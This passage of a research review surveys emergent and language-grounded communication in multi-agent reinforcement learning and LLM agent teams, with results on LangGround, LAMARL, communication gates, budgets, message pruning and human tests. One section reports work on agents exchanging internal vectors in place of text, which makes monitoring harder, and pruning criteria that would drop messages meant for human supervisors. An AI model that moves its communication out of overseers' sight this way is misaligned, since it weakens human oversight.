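where $x$ is a prompt, and $P_{HL}$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that human language and the model give to each combination of reasoning and answer. They prove that rewarding only the answer sets no upper bound on drift, while training a model to imitate a fixed collection of texts does. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach.

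The second theorem depends on counting the answer as part of the language, so it is less of a threat to the remedies above than it sounds. Under this definition, a model that reasoned in plain English and never made a mistake would have drifted infinitely far, because people make mistakes. Sullivan and Koller accept that a change in the answers alone can produce the divergence. They reply that if a model writes the reasoning that leads people to a wrong answer and then gives the right one, its words must have changed their meaning. That seems fair for such cases, but it doesn't show that correct reasoning has to be hard to read. They also leave open how much reward agents would lose under a practical cap. A lower maximum reward may not affect agents that score far below it, and in the translation game of Lee and colleagues the constraints raised the task score.

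Experiments by Sullivan and Koller suggest when drift is likely. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, either by reward or by imitation. Other small models then tried to guess the final answer from part of the written reasoning. Llama and Gemma, which solved few of the problems before training, became harder to follow under reward training than under imitation. Qwen, which could already solve many of them, showed almost no difference. For both Llama and Gemma, models from separate reward runs also followed each other's reasoning less well than models from separate imitation runs. This resembles the incompatible codes that separate runs of self-play produce. However, the experiments tested chains of thought rather than messages to a teammate, and the readers were models rather than humans.

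### LangGround: sentences from language-model players

The early remedies relied on captions or translations, which exist in large numbers. Few people have recorded what they would say while chasing prey on a grid. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, had GPT-4 produce such messages instead. Their method, LangGround, works as follows:

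1. Play the task with language models. A text interface describes to each GPT-4 agent what it can see and what its teammates last said. The agent replies with an action and a message. The prompts explain the rules but give no advice on coordination or on what to say.
2. Build a dataset. Each entry links an observation and an action to the message GPT-4 sent at that moment. The datasets hold about 1,900 to 2,550 entries per task.
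3. Turn the messages into vectors. An embedding model from OpenAI converts each sentence into 256 numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
4. Train new agents by reinforcement learning. These are small networks that send each other vectors of 256 numbers. Whenever an agent's observation and action match an entry in the dataset, training pulls its message towards the vector of the GPT-4 sentence.
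5. Translate. To show a message in English, the system looks up the sentence in the dataset whose vector is closest. In the other direction, it embeds an English sentence and passes the vector to the agents.

The training loss is

$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda \sum_t\sum_i\big[1-\cos(c_t^i,\, r_t^i)\big]$$

where $L_{RL}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, $c_t^i$ the message of agent $i$ at time $t$, and $r_t^i$ the vector of the reference sentence. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a perfectly aligned message adds nothing to the loss. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of sounding like GPT-4. When Li and colleagues set it too high, the agents failed to learn the task, and when they set it too low, the messages didn't align with the sentences.

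The agents never compose sentences and their messages are translated by lookup, so whatever they send comes out as fluent English. If a message drifted from its intended meaning, it would appear as a well-formed sentence about the wrong thing.

Li and colleagues tested LangGround in Predator-Prey and a search-and-rescue game. In the rescue game, three specialists look for five bombs in five rooms and defuse them by cutting coloured wires in the right order. Each has cutters for only two of the three colours, so they depend on each other. Over three training runs, LangGround agents roughly matched the best ungrounded agents in Predator-Prey and finished the rescue game in fewer steps than any of them. Li and colleagues think grounding helped because the reference messages come from competent play, which gives the agents hints about what to do as well as what to say.

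### Situations without a reference sentence

No dataset covers every situation, so it matters whether agents can describe situations for which they had no example. Li and colleagues tested this on a 10-by-10 Predator-Prey grid by varying the share of situations that had a reference sentence. They then compared the agents' messages in situations without one to the messages GPT-4 had generated in the same situations.

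| Share of grounding data used in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.188 | 0.304 | 0.667 | 0.775 |
| BLEU (0 to 1) | 0.224 | 0.308 | 0.498 | 0.633 |

At 100% coverage there should be no ungrounded situations left to measure, and Li and colleagues do not explain what that column refers to. It may give the scores for ordinary situations. The other columns show that agents can extend the language to some new cases, but this ability falls steeply somewhere between 75% and 50% coverage. A dataset from a handful of games could easily leave larger gaps in a richer task.

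In a smaller test, they kept the prey out of four cells during training and then placed it in those cells. Cosine similarity to the GPT-4 messages stayed between 0.78 and 0.82. The printed example messages give the correct cell for three of the four locations, but the one for prey at (1,1) puts it at (1,0). The average scores for (1,1) were 0.81 in cosine similarity and 0.41 in BLEU, compared with 0.81 and 0.27 for (1,3), where the example is correct. One example is little evidence about an average, but it shows the risk that a coordinate wrong by one character can send a teammate to the wrong place.

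### Mixed teams with a GPT-4 teammate

LangGround is designed for ad hoc teamwork, in which agents work with partners they have not trained with. Li and colleagues teamed one GPT-4 agent with two trained agents and counted the steps each team took to finish, over 24 episodes per team. They mainly compared LangGround with agents that had learned to send compressed versions of their observations, with no tie to human language. The table gives means and standard deviations, and fewer steps are better.

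| Team | Predator-Prey, limited vision | Predator-Prey, own cell only | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three LangGround agents | 4.3 ± 1.2 | 10.9 ± 4.5 | 22.0 ± 4.2 |
| Three GPT-4 agents | 6.8 ± 5.2 | 11.6 ± 5.3 | 15.9 ± 3.4 |
| Two LangGround, one GPT-4 | 8.5 ± 5.8 | 15.5 ± 4.8 | 23.2 ± 10.6 |
| Two ungrounded, one GPT-4 | 10.3 ± 6.5 | 17.5 ± 4.6 | 20.3 ± 9.1 |
| Two silent, one GPT-4 | 10.6 ± 5.7 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 32.4 ± 13.5 |

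LangGround did better than the ungrounded agents in both versions of Predator-Prey, but worse in the rescue game, where it took 23.2 steps against their 20.3. None of these differences is statistically reliable. With 24 episodes each, the 2.9-step gap in the rescue game has a standard error of about 2.9 steps, and the gaps of 1.8 and 2.0 steps in Predator-Prey have standard errors of about 1.8 and 1.4, respectively. LangGround's advantage over silent agents is clearer, at least in the two harder settings. The silent teams that couldn't see beyond their own cell used all 20 permitted steps in every episode.

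In the rescue game, mixed teams with ungrounded agents finished 12 steps sooner than mixed teams with silent agents, even though GPT-4 couldn't understand the ungrounded agents' messages. The two trained agents probably still understood each other. A mixed team's finishing time therefore depends both on how well the trained agents communicate with each other and on how well they communicate with GPT-4 in human language, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

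Li and colleagues suggest that the rescue result arose because reward shapes messages more strongly in a hard task, making them less interpretable to outsiders. Their other figures give this only limited support. They weighted grounding ten times more heavily in the rescue game than in Predator-Prey, and the average gain in similarity to GPT-4's sentences was nearly the same (0.79 against 0.81 and 0.82), although it varied more. Another possible explanation is that the rescue game calls for requests and plans, which a dataset indexed by one agent's observation and action captures poorly. Li and colleagues say future versions should cover beliefs, intentions and requests.

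### LAMARL: agents that write the words themselves

*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) presents LAMARL, in which agents instead send actual words from a small vocabulary, with one token per word. The Predator-Prey vocabulary has six words: *prey*, *north*, *south*, *east*, *west* and *center*. An "oracle", a hand-written program that uses no language model, converts an agent's observation into the correct description, such as "Prey North".

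Agents learn the language through two losses on top of the usual reinforcement learning. A captioning loss trains them to produce the oracle's description of an observation $o$ word by word:

$$L_{capt} = -\sum_k \log \hat p\,(w_k \mid o, w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})$$

A contrastive loss trains them to understand descriptions. It pulls together the internal vector $v_j$ of a team's observations and the vector $u_j$ of the matching description, and pushes apart pairs that don't belong together:

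$$L_{con} = -\sum_{j}\cos(v_j,u_j) + \sum_{j\neq k}\cos(v_j,u_k)$$

Because these losses differ greatly in size, the program divides each one by its value in the previous round of training.

Toquebiau and colleagues tested LAMARL on five tasks: two versions of Predator-Prey, a foraging game in which some resources need several agents at once, a game in which two agents must find landmarks of the same colour, and one in which each agent knows only its partner's destination. Over seven runs per task, LAMARL had the best final performance in all five and learned fastest in three. Its messages averaged 1.19 words, while the competing agents sent two or four decimal numbers.

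The ablations, which remove or replace one part of the system at a time, help to explain the gain:

- Agents that sent their own words did about as well as agents that sent the oracle's perfect descriptions, so they had learned the language properly.
- Agents that learned the language but never communicated still beat silent agents that had not learned it.
- Agents that sent their raw observations did worse than all the variants that communicated in language, although their messages contained more information.

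The result for silent agents makes task scores harder to interpret. Learning to describe what they see helps agents represent the situation, even if no one receives the description. A higher reward after language training therefore comes partly from better perception, not just better messages.

To test how agents work with unfamiliar partners, Toquebiau and colleagues assembled teams of four from separate training runs. The performance of LAMARL teams fell only moderately when every member came from a different run, as one would hope, since all the runs learned from the same oracle. The result is weaker evidence of how the agents would do with partners who speak differently, as a person might.

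They also typed in messages by hand. When no prey was in sight, agents that received "north" moved north more often than agents that received nothing, and the other direction words mostly worked the same way. The effect of "west" was less clear because these agents already tended to go west. This is evidence that a person could direct the agents with simple words, but no person read the agents' messages or played on the team.

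### Why the two studies disagree about LangGround

Toquebiau and colleagues also compared LAMARL with their own version of LangGround, which did poorly. They grouped the agents' internal message vectors by the description each one should correspond to, then computed a silhouette score, which is close to 1 when the groups are compact and well separated and about 0 when they overlap. LAMARL scored 0.59 and the LangGround version 0.06. With partners from other runs, the LangGround version lost about as much performance as agents with no grounding. In the landmark game, it did hardly better than no communication.

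These results do not directly contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the two systems differ. Most obviously, the original sends messages of 256 numbers and the later version sends only four, which leaves far less room for the geometry of a language embedding. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4's messages about what an agent saw and was doing as reference text, while the later version used the oracle's short descriptions of observations. The training algorithms, the rules for combining messages and the games are different too.

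The tests with new partners also measured different things. Li and colleagues translated each message into the nearest stored sentence before GPT-4 read it, which removes small deviations. In the later study, the agents received each other's raw vectors, so any deviation between training runs could confuse them. LAMARL's words have the same advantage as stored sentences, because "north" is the same token in every run.

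The silhouette comparison also somewhat favours LAMARL, because LAMARL's score comes from the vector that feeds directly into the network producing the descriptions, and those same descriptions define the groups. A fairer test would run the original LangGround, with 256 numbers and its translation step, on the tasks of Toquebiau and colleagues. Until then, the safest conclusion is that pulling vectors towards sentence embeddings can produce a useful shared language, but the result is sensitive to the setup. Having agents produce words from a fixed vocabulary looks more robust, but it requires a designer to decide beforehand what is worth saying.

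### Newer systems and the move away from text

Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, try to combine short discrete messages with the grounding of LangGround. Their system, GLC, minimises

$$L = L_{policy} + \lambda_A L_{align} + \lambda_R L_{recon} + \lambda_C L_{contra}$$

The alignment loss is LangGround's cosine loss, applied after a network turns the agent's symbols into a vector. The reconstruction loss requires that the symbols preserve what the agent observed. The contrastive loss makes messages from different agents similar if they are sent within five steps of each other in the same episode. This should help agents agree on a code, though it might also make messages too similar when agents see different things at the same moment. Du and colleagues raise $\lambda_R$ gradually, so that agents explore before they compress.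 They report better task performance, efficiency and interpretability than their baselines, which included LangGround. The reference sentences again came from language-model agents.

Other recent work goes in the opposite direction, helping agents use human-style text. In the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Srikanth and colleagues describe an encoder, trained on logs of language-model agents, that lets reinforcement-learning agents use free-text messages. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (Ravanbakhsh and Moradi, 2026) uses a language model to turn a person's instructions into cues for a simulated team of robots. Neither design affects what the agents tell people.

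Meanwhile, some developers of language-model teams are deliberately replacing text, at least in part. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) presents a way for models to exchange internal vectors instead of words, and acknowledges that this makes debugging and monitoring harder. *HyLaT* (2026) proposes keeping answers, commitments and final decisions in readable text while sending explanations and intermediate reasoning as vectors. An observer could then follow what the agents decide but might not be able to tell why.

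### Similarity scores and stand-ins for people

LangGround's claim to be interpretable rests on cosine similarity and BLEU, both computed against sentences that GPT-4 wrote. Data from Lazaridou and colleagues show that such scores can miss what helps people understand a message. Compared with the plain captioning model, their best reranker produced messages that were slightly less probable, both as English and as descriptions of the picture, and that overlapped with human captions about as much. Yet people chose the right scene 86% of the time with the reranker and 78% with the plain captions, because the reranker picked details that distinguished the two scenes. For the reranker, none of the four text measures significantly predicted which messages people would understand.

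The mixed-team results have a related weakness. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of people to save time and resources, and the same version of GPT-4 had written the reference sentences. The teammate was meant to be unfamiliar, but it was reading sentences in its own style. It also received every message as text between turns, so it couldn't miss one while busy. Li and colleagues state in their conference slides that the agents can share information with humans and respond to human messages, but the results there come from teams with language models.

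A stand-in listener can be useful if researchers check it against people. Lazaridou and colleagues trained one on captions chosen to distinguish the two scenes, then kept it fixed. For most speakers, its success rate was within five percentage points of people's, far closer than that of the agents that had learned together with the speakers. But it became less reliable when speakers were trained to succeed with it. A speaker that learned from both captions and reward succeeded 80% of the time with the stand-in and 68% with people. The figures for one reranker were 93% and 86%. Only the reranker that had previously done best had similar rates with both, at 88% and 87%. A check made before training may therefore no longer hold afterwards, so speakers need to be tested with people again once training ends.

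## Simulations that limit how often agents speak

Even plainly worded messages are of little use to a person who receives more than they can read. If ten cars share a junction and each reports at every step, a human driver in one of them gets nine messages per step. Robots with a weak radio link have a similar problem, which motivates much of the research on sending fewer messages. Simulations can measure how many messages a team of agents can drop before its results get worse.

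### The gate

A gate is a small network that determines at each step whether an agent's message goes out. Singh and colleagues added one to CommNet in 2018 and called the result IC3Net. The gate of agent $j'$ takes in the agent's hidden state $h_{j'}$ and outputs $g_{j'}$, which is 1 for sending and 0 for silence. Agent $j$ then receives

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\,C\sum_{j'\neq j} g_{j'}\,h_{j'}$$

where $C$ is a learned matrix. A silent agent simply adds zeros to the average.

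The rewards affected how often the gates opened. When the predators in Predator-Prey competed with each other, they rarely spoke, and they stopped once they had reached the prey. When each predator gained from the others' success, the gates stayed open almost all the time. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest always keeping the gate open in cooperative tasks, which also speeds up training. Human-agent teams are usually cooperative, and in such tasks the ordinary reward gives an agent no reason to hold back a useless message.

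### Why reward alone trains the gate poorly

The obvious remedy is to charge agents for speaking. With $s(m_t)$ as the amount of communication at time $t$ and $\lambda$ as the charge, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\Big[\sum_i \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, s(m_t)\Big]$$

In practice this is unstable. The rewards that REINFORCE relies on may come long after the gate's decision. *Early to Share, Late to Save* (Gupta, Yakolli and Gautam, 2026) puts this delay at 15 to 20 steps in robot navigation, and every other decision made in the meantime adds noise. The gate and the code also depend on each other. Early in training the messages mean nothing, so staying silent doesn't reduce the reward, and the gate may close before the agents have developed a useful code.

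*Towards True Lossless Sparse Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) analyses a further problem, caused by the size of the charge. Suppose a collision loses 10 points and a message lowers the risk of one by one percentage point. The message is then worth 0.1 points, so agents charged 0.2 per message do better to drop it and accept more crashes. A charge of 0.01 would in theory remove only messages that are nearly worthless, but so small a signal is easily lost in the noise of training.

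One way round this is to take the gate out of reward training altogether. Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, gives each agent a belief $b$, a list of eight probabilities computed from its hidden state. Agent $i$ writes to agent $j$ only if their beliefs at the previous step differed by more than a threshold:

$$D_{KL}\big(b^i_{t-1}\,\Vert\, b^j_{t-1}\big) > \epsilon$$

On a large Predator-Prey grid, the best of four thresholds gave 42% success, compared with 31% for IC3Net. On a smaller grid, IC3Net did better than all four. Kaman wanted steadier gates, but over all of training the communication rate varied more with this rule than with IC3Net (a standard deviation of 0.17 against 0.15). The rate did settle after early swings. The rule also requires agents to know each other's previous beliefs, which are the kind of private information that messages are supposed to provide.

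### Fewer recipients or shorter messages

A gate stops an agent from messaging anyone, while targeting selects who receives its messages. Karten and colleagues treat gating as the special case of targeting in which an agent closes all its links at once. *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (2026) reviews selective communication and lists many variants, including methods that send only after a triggering event, estimate a message's usefulness or tailor messages to particular teammates. Most of them assume that messages arrive without delay. Language models can be prompted to make the same choices. In one setup in *MASBench* (2026), an agent first decides whether to send anything and then picks one teammate within range.

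Targeting messages matters for a human teammate because a communication budget usually limits how many messages each agent sends, while the person's workload depends on how many they receive. If nine cars each broadcast on 30% of steps, a human driver still receives an average of 2.7 messages per step.

Compression reduces the content of each message. The information bottleneck, a common way to do this, looks for a message $M$ that retains what matters for the receiver's decision $Y$ and discards the rest of the observation $X$:

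$$\max\; I(M;Y) - \beta\, I(X;M)$$

The last term measures complexity in the same way as Tucker and colleagues' work on human-like codes. Suppose an agent has to report one of nine equally likely places during a 40-step game. It uses about 63 bits whether it names the exact place at every second step or one of three groups of places at every step. But a person would get 20 precise messages in the first case and 40 vague ones in the second.

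### The Enforcers: training agents to keep to a budget

In the 2022 study that also tested agents' messages on people, Karten and colleagues trained a gate in three phases. They called the method the Enforcers. The reward in every phase is

$$R = R_{env} - \lambda R_{comm}$$

where $R_{env}$ is the task reward. A team moves to the next phase once it reaches a set level of success.

1. Open gate. The agents send a message at every step and $R_{comm}$ is zero, so they can learn the task and a code together.
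2. Reward for speaking. The gate starts to learn, with $R_{comm} = |1-c|$, where $c$ is the share of available moments at which the agent speaks. Subtracting this term favours constant communication and keeps the gate from closing abruptly.
3. Budget. The term for speaking gives way to one that depends on how far the agent is from its budget $b$.

The budget term has the form of a PID controller, the kind of device that holds a car at a set speed. Its proportional part measures the current distance from the budget:

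$$R_P = \begin{cases}\dfrac{b-c}{b} & c \le b\\[2mm] \dfrac{b-c}{1-b} & c > b\end{cases}$$

With a budget of 0.3, an agent that speaks 10% of the time gets $(0.3-0.1)/0.3 = 0.667$. One that speaks 50% of the time gets $(0.3-0.5)/0.7 = -0.286$. The scale runs from 1 for complete silence to −1 for constant speech. The other two parts are the change since the last measurement and the running total:

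$$R_D^{t} = R_P^{t} - R_P^{t-1}, \qquad R_I^{t} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} R_P^{k}$$

$$R_{comm} = \lambda_P R_P + \lambda_D R_D + \lambda_I R_I$$

The derivative part responds to sudden changes in the speaking rate. The integral part makes a small but persistent deviation count for more over time. Karten and colleagues capped the integral at 50 and gave it a weight of 0.02, so it can contribute at most 1, as much as the proportional part.

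As printed, the proportional part has the wrong sign for an equation that subtracts it, so an agent would gain reward when above its budget and lose reward when below it. Karten's (2023) master's thesis, *Emergent Communication and Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Teams*, reprints the formula with the same sign and somewhat different weights. The trained teams did cut their communication, so the program presumably applied the term differently, perhaps by adding it to the reward for each message sent.

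### Results in Traffic Junction

Karten and colleagues trained teams with prototype tokens for two versions of blind Traffic Junction, over three runs each.

| Budget | Easy: actual speaking rate | Easy: success | Medium: actual speaking rate | Medium: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 95.9% |
| 90% | 88.9% | 98.3% | 88.3% | 95.5% |
| 70% | 78.1% | 98.6% | 68.2% | 94.6% |
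| 50% | 58.8% | 98.0% | 44.5% | 94.7% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 98.3% | 26.1% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 19.5% | 95.9% | not reported | not reported |

Cutting communication by about 70% lowered the success rate by one percentage point in the easy task and 2.8 points in the medium one. In the medium task, this meant failures rose by about two-thirds, from 4.1% to 6.9% of games. The budget is a soft limit, since teams in the easy task exceeded both the 70% and 50% budgets.

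The method improved on an ordinary learned gate, which reached 92.0% in the medium task after 1,518 rounds of training. Teams trained with the Enforcers reached 94.7%, matching the result for the 50% budget, after about 1,120 rounds, including the 927 they needed to learn the task with the gate open. For their experiment with people, Karten and colleagues describe 30% as the minimum frequency that doesn't sacrifice performance, but in the medium task performance fell by nearly three points at that frequency.

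Karten and colleagues admit that the method still has high variance and depends on carefully chosen weights. Outside narrow ranges, the teams did not converge to their budgets. Anyone who uses the Enforcers in a new task should therefore expect to search for new weights.

### Null tokens and sparsity without loss

The agents could drop so many messages partly because they often sent a "null" token, which carried no information. Cars tended to announce themselves on entering the junction and then sent information only at key points along their route. Karten and colleagues estimate that a gate could block at least 30% of all messages in Traffic Junction without harm.

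Their follow-up paper turns this observation into a method. Karten and colleagues define communication as lossless and sparse if the team first reaches its highest task reward and then sends as few messages as possible while keeping that reward. The remaining share of messages is the lossless budget, $b^*$. Their system, IMGS-MAC, looks for it in three steps:

1. Train the team with the gate open and an extra loss. Each agent has to reconstruct the situation of the whole team, $s_t$, from its own hidden state and the messages it receives. The loss is $\lambda_1\lVert s_t - \hat s_t\rVert^2$, where $\hat s_t$ is the reconstruction.
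2. Test every message the trained team uses. If sending it changes the reward by no more than about 0.001, the message is null.
3. Put the null messages in a table and block them. The agents need no further training.

The reconstruction loss makes messages more specific. In the medium version of Traffic Junction, a token stood for about 16 observations in IC3Net and about 5 in IMGS-MAC. The next table compares the lossless budgets, averaged over ten runs, with those of I2C, an earlier method that estimates a message's causal effect on its recipient.

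| Task and type of message | IMGS-MAC | I2C |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction, easy, vectors | 0.61 | – |
| Traffic Junction, easy, tokens | 0.82 | – |
| Traffic Junction, medium, tokens | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Traffic Junction, hard, vectors | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Predator-Prey, hard, vectors | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Predator-Prey, hard, tokens | 0.26 | 0.48 |

These numbers are specific to the teams that were trained, and other teams could get different ones on the same tasks. In the hard version of Traffic Junction, the standard deviation between runs was 0.25, about half the average. Karten and colleagues also found that after blocking some messages they could remove others too, so the true minimum may be lower.

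For budgets below $b^*$, IMGS-MAC trains the gate for a short extra period with a penalty on excess messages. With a budget of 0.7, learning to communicate first and adding the limit later took about half as much training as learning everything at once. As the budget shrank, success fell gradually towards the level of teams that don't communicate.

The null test doesn't show why a message failed to affect the reward. In the medium Traffic Junction, 96% of the tokens that IC3Net agents sent were null. Those agents also learned the task less well than the IMGS-MAC agents, so many of their tokens may have been null because the team never developed a working communication code. The test's result also depends on the listener, since a repeated warning is redundant for a network that has stored the first one but could save a person who missed it.

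### Agents that remember what they heard

Sparse codes can depend heavily on memory. In Karten and colleagues' Traffic Junction simulations, agents used the same token in different lanes and whether they were about to drive on or brake. A single token was therefore ambiguous, and the receiving agent had to interpret it using earlier messages, traces of which its hidden state preserves automatically.

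Gupta and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation of two robots that follow written directions through a building. Each robot could send at most three messages per episode. The researchers trained the gate on labels, without reward. To make the labels, they ran the robots without communication and marked the steps at which one robot chose wrongly while its partner chose correctly.

The trained gate opened at 83% of the first three steps and at about 1% of the next four. Even after the messages stopped, the early ones kept the robots' hidden states more alike than they would have been without communication. But they barely improved navigation. In unfamiliar buildings, the robot that had to travel the full route reached its goal 8.7% of the time without messages, and 8.9% of the time with either three messages or an unlimited number. Gupta and colleagues also describe a comparison rule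 that speaks at every step until the budget runs out, which aligned the hidden states slightly better than the gate's learned timing did (0.078 against 0.072).

A person who joins such a team would have to remember early announcements, keep track of who sent them and infer from silence that nothing important has changed. The fact that agents with this kind of memory often succeed is not evidence that people can do the same. Karten and colleagues tested this with human drivers in their Traffic Junction experiment.

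### Pruning messages in teams of language models

In teams of language models, each message becomes part of the reader's prompt, so longer messages cost more. Developers measure length in text tokens, which are words or pieces of words rather than symbols from an invented code. In *Cut the Crap*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024) represent the team as a graph whose links carry one agent's output to another in the same round or the next. They call communication redundant if the team does at least as well without some of the links. When they randomly removed 10% to 30% of the links from teams of four GPT-3.5 agents, performance on exam questions rose by up to 2.83%.

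Their system, AgentPrune, learns a weight for every link from the team's scores, then removes the weakest links and leaves the rest fixed. It reduced token use in existing frameworks by 28% to 73%. *AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also removes whole agents from individual rounds. It used 21.6% fewer prompt tokens and 18.4% fewer reply tokens than earlier methods, and its average score was 1.14 points higher. With a small Llama model, the average score over six sets of questions was 64.2% for one model working alone, 65.7% for a full team over several rounds and 68.7% for the pruned team.

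Later systems differ mainly in how they choose what to cut:

- Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSieve*, start from a language model's judgement of which links look useful and gradually rely more on the team's results.
- *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication* (2025) selects a new set of agents and links for each question.
- *CONCAT* (2026) looks for ways to remove redundant messages without training for a specific task.
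- *MOC* (2026) merges similar messages and asks for a result less than half as long as the two originals combined, which is compression rather than silence.

These savings are partly due to the tasks. In the exam-style tests used for AgentPrune and AgentDropout, every agent sees the same question, so another agent's message seldom contains a fact that the recipient lacks. In blind Traffic Junction, by contrast, each car has information that the others can get only through messages. The definition of redundancy is also narrow. *M3Prune* (2026) likewise calls a link redundant if removing it doesn't harm task performance. By that standard, a message that serves only to keep a human supervisor informed is redundant.

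*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, attributes much of the redundancy to the overhead of ordinary prose, which developers can remove by reformatting messages, without any training. A model that reads structured data easily can do without the connecting words, but a person may need them to follow the argument. Another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), found few systems that reward individual messages for their contribution to the result, and no unified theory of what agents should send.

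In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) studied tasks in which agents hold different information. In one task, an agent had a table of yes-or-no entries and its partner knew which entry mattered. With a limit of 64 text tokens, the team answered all 100 cases correctly when the partner first said which entry it needed, and 74 when the table holder had to send entries without knowing which one was needed. A compact hexadecimal encoding eliminated this difference for tables of up to 64 entries, because the whole table then fit within the limit.

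For tables of 1,024 entries, the encoding fit into 256 text tokens, but the model that received it answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. It got all 25 right after Chu and Shen raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Shortening the message gave the reader more work, which a person could not easily do in the middle of a task.

Very short messages can also leave out information the team needs. In another task, one agent knew which product a customer had ordered and a second knew the specifications of the product delivered. When the agents exchanged only their estimates of the probability of a match, the team was right in 44 of 60 cases. When the second agent forwarded the specifications, the team was right in all 60. In *TeamGym* (2026), which also splits information between agents, the largest gains came from raising the message limit from 32 to 128 text tokens.

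### Budgets fixed by a designer, fitted to a task or adapted to a listener

"Adaptive" sparsity can mean different things. With the Enforcers, a designer picks a budget, such as 30%, and training adapts the agents to it. The navigation study's limit of three messages per robot is the same kind of budget. Agents can learn when to send messages, but the limit stays the same whether the junction is empty or crowded.

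Some methods fit a message budget to the task by measuring how much communication a team can do without. IMGS-MAC does this with its lossless budgets, and *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication* does it by choosing new links for each question. These methods adapt to the difficulty of the problem and the abilities of the trained agents, but they would send the same messages to a human beginner as to a human expert.

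A budget that adapts to the receiver would depend on what the receiver already knows, has missed or has time to read. The rule proposed by Kaman partly adapts in this way among agents, since an agent may write to one partner and skip another whose beliefs are close to its own. With a human partner, the system can't read beliefs from a hidden state and would have to estimate them from behaviour. It would have to estimate workload too. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) presents an algorithm for estimating speech workload, one component of overall workload, and argues that an adaptive system needs estimates of all the components. Karten and colleagues suggest that each person may need a different message frequency, and leave a method for finding it to future work.

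## Experiments in which people learn an agent's code

Sending fewer messages helps a person only if they understand the ones that remain. To test this, researchers usually replace one member of a team of trained agents with a person. The other agents no longer learn, so only the person can adapt. Some of these experiments give no feedback, so they measure whether people understand a message at first sight. Others show people the outcome of every attempt, which also tests whether they can learn the code with practice.

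### Guessing what an unlabelled token means

Because prototype tokens are points in a continuous space, researchers can plot a code as a map. Tucker and colleagues trained five pairs of agents on a reference game with ten classes of picture, six of animals and four of vehicles, using tokens with two coordinates. They then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to act as the listener. Each participant saw a map with eight tokens as blue dots labeled with their class names and a ninth as an unlabeled red dot. The participant had only the red dot's position to go on when choosing between two pictures, one from each of the two classes not named on the map.

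People chose correctly 70% of the time, where chance was 50%. With a map made from a language model's embeddings of the English class names, they chose correctly 66% of the time. The difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = .073).

The average includes one trained pair on whose map people scored 49%, compared with between 70% and 79% on the maps from the other four. This pair had never reached a high reward in training, and its tokens for animals and vehicles had not separated. Without that pair, people averaged about 75%, and the advantage over the language-model map became highly significant (p < .0001). A developer could have spotted the failure from the training reward alone, which makes excluding the pair after the fact less suspect than it would normally be. A more serious problem is that the test treats all 2,093 responses as independent, although they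 came from 253 people looking at six maps, only one of which used language-model embeddings. That is too few maps to tell which kind is better in general.

The two missing classes were always one animal and one vehicle, so participants only had to see whether the red dot lay nearer to the animals or to the vehicles. They did not have to tell the token for "dog" from the token for "cat". The partial credit in the agents' training encourages this grouping into animals and vehicles. The experiment therefore shows that people can read the broad layout of a code once someone has labelled most of it. Participants took 59 seconds per task on average, far longer than a driver at a junction would have.

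### Agents that listen to people

Tucker and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, with people describing pictures and agents choosing between them. They fixed the agents' tokens at the embeddings of the class names and mixed 100 labelled examples into self-play. For each of the 24 pairs of one animal and one vehicle, they trained five teams that never saw either class. Then 51 people wrote short descriptions of pictures, and an embedding model turned these descriptions into vectors that the listening agents could receive.

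| Type of message in training | Class names, familiar classes | Class names, new classes | People's captions, familiar classes | People's captions, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype tokens | 93% | 58% | 70% | 56% |
| Continuous vectors | 91% | 55% | 73% | 53% |
| One-hot tokens | 96% | 50% | not possible | not possible |

One-hot agents cannot receive a caption because no token corresponds to it. The other agents interpreted captions about familiar classes fairly well, though much less reliably than class names alone. Part of that drop occurred because Tucker and colleagues drew each caption at random from those written for the same class, so a description of a small white dog might accompany a photo of a large brown one.

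The 56% accuracy on new classes is only six points above chance, and the choice was again between an animal and a vehicle. Replacing the class name with the word "animal" or "vehicle" raised accuracy on new classes slightly, from 58% to 60%, which suggests that the listeners relied mainly on this broad grouping. The grouping also lowered accuracy on familiar classes. In a version without partial credit, accuracy on captions rose from 70% to 76% for familiar classes and fell from 56% to 54% for new ones. A designer may therefore have to choose between a code that works better with unfamiliar words and one that separates familiar things precisely.

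### Parent and Lost Child

Neither of these tests gave people a chance to learn the code by using it. Karten and colleagues provided one in Parent and Lost Child, played on a 9-by-9 grid. They recruited 106 people online and removed 30 who didn't finish or who failed an attention check. Of the remaining 76, one group worked with an agent that used prototype tokens and the other with an agent that used one-hot tokens. Everyone played 20 games in each role, and the order of the roles varied between participants:

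- As the child, the person saw numbered tokens on a panel beside the grid and picked one to send. They then watched a replay of the agent's search for the child.
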